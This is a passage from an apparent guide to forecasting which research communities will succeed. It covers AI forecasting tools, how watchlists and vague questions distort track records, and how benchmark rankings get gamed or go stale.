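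These systems are also cheap. One forecast on whether colds would become half as common by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, monthly forecasts for all 60 communities would cost $5,760 a year. A forecaster could use the systems to monitor the 48 communities outside the watchlist and to suggest mechanisms and likely obstacles for the 12 on it. The forecaster should record the system's probabilities in the sealed file separately from their own, so that they can learn from the results which to trust.

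### How watchlists go wrong

Watchlists tend to grow because adding a community feels safer than removing one. A long enough list will contain the next success regardless of the forecaster's skill. Gracia found that extending his lists from 20 topics to 60 nearly doubled the share of successes they caught, but a smaller share of the listed topics succeeded. The simplest protection is to fix the list's length, so that every new entry replaces an old one. Questions about a removed community should stay open and count towards the score. Otherwise the forecaster can improve the record by dropping likely failures just before their deadlines.

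Hits are also easier to remember than misses, and hindsight can affect which method a forecaster chooses. On an earlier version of Gracia's test, the best combination of methods found 88 successes when he picked it after seeing the scores, but the same procedure found 82 when he picked without seeing them. Anyone who tries several ways of ranking communities should report all of them or choose one before the outcomes are known. The score should also include surprises from communities outside the pool, since they show whether the entry rule is too narrow.

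Vague questions let almost any result count as a success. For example, the answer to "Is Jev much faster than a language model?" depends on the language model, because the speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 193 times. Before sealing a question, the forecaster can give a colleague two or three hypothetical outcomes and ask how the question would resolve under each. If the two disagree, the question needs rewriting.

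Signals become less reliable once funding depends on them. If investors start to reward replications, for example, people will produce more things that look like replications. A simple count of these could easily mislead, as the ranking of Jev-like models shows. Benchmark Heaven found that one imitation's repository had no trained model and a configuration file identical to another project's. A separate service that outscored everything in the ranking was running Jev itself. Neither project is independent evidence, even if nobody meant to deceive.

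Companies can also choose the test that suits them. Jev led that ranking because accuracy, calibration, speed and cost each counted for a quarter of the score. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, was more accurate, scoring 97 to Jev's 90, but its higher cost put it eleventh. A forecaster should decide which of these qualities matter before looking at the results.

Benchmarks become less useful over time even when nobody cheats. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI systems often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. It recommends keeping test questions hidden, adding new ones frequently, and using testers outside the large laboratories. Every question on a watchlist therefore needs a recorded backup test and a rule for when to switch to it.

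Keeping the list private also helps. If a well-known forecaster publishes a list of promising communities, the attention may bring those communities money, staff and citations, and the forecast would then partly cause the growth it predicted. With a sealed list, the forecaster can later show what it contained without having influenced the outcome.
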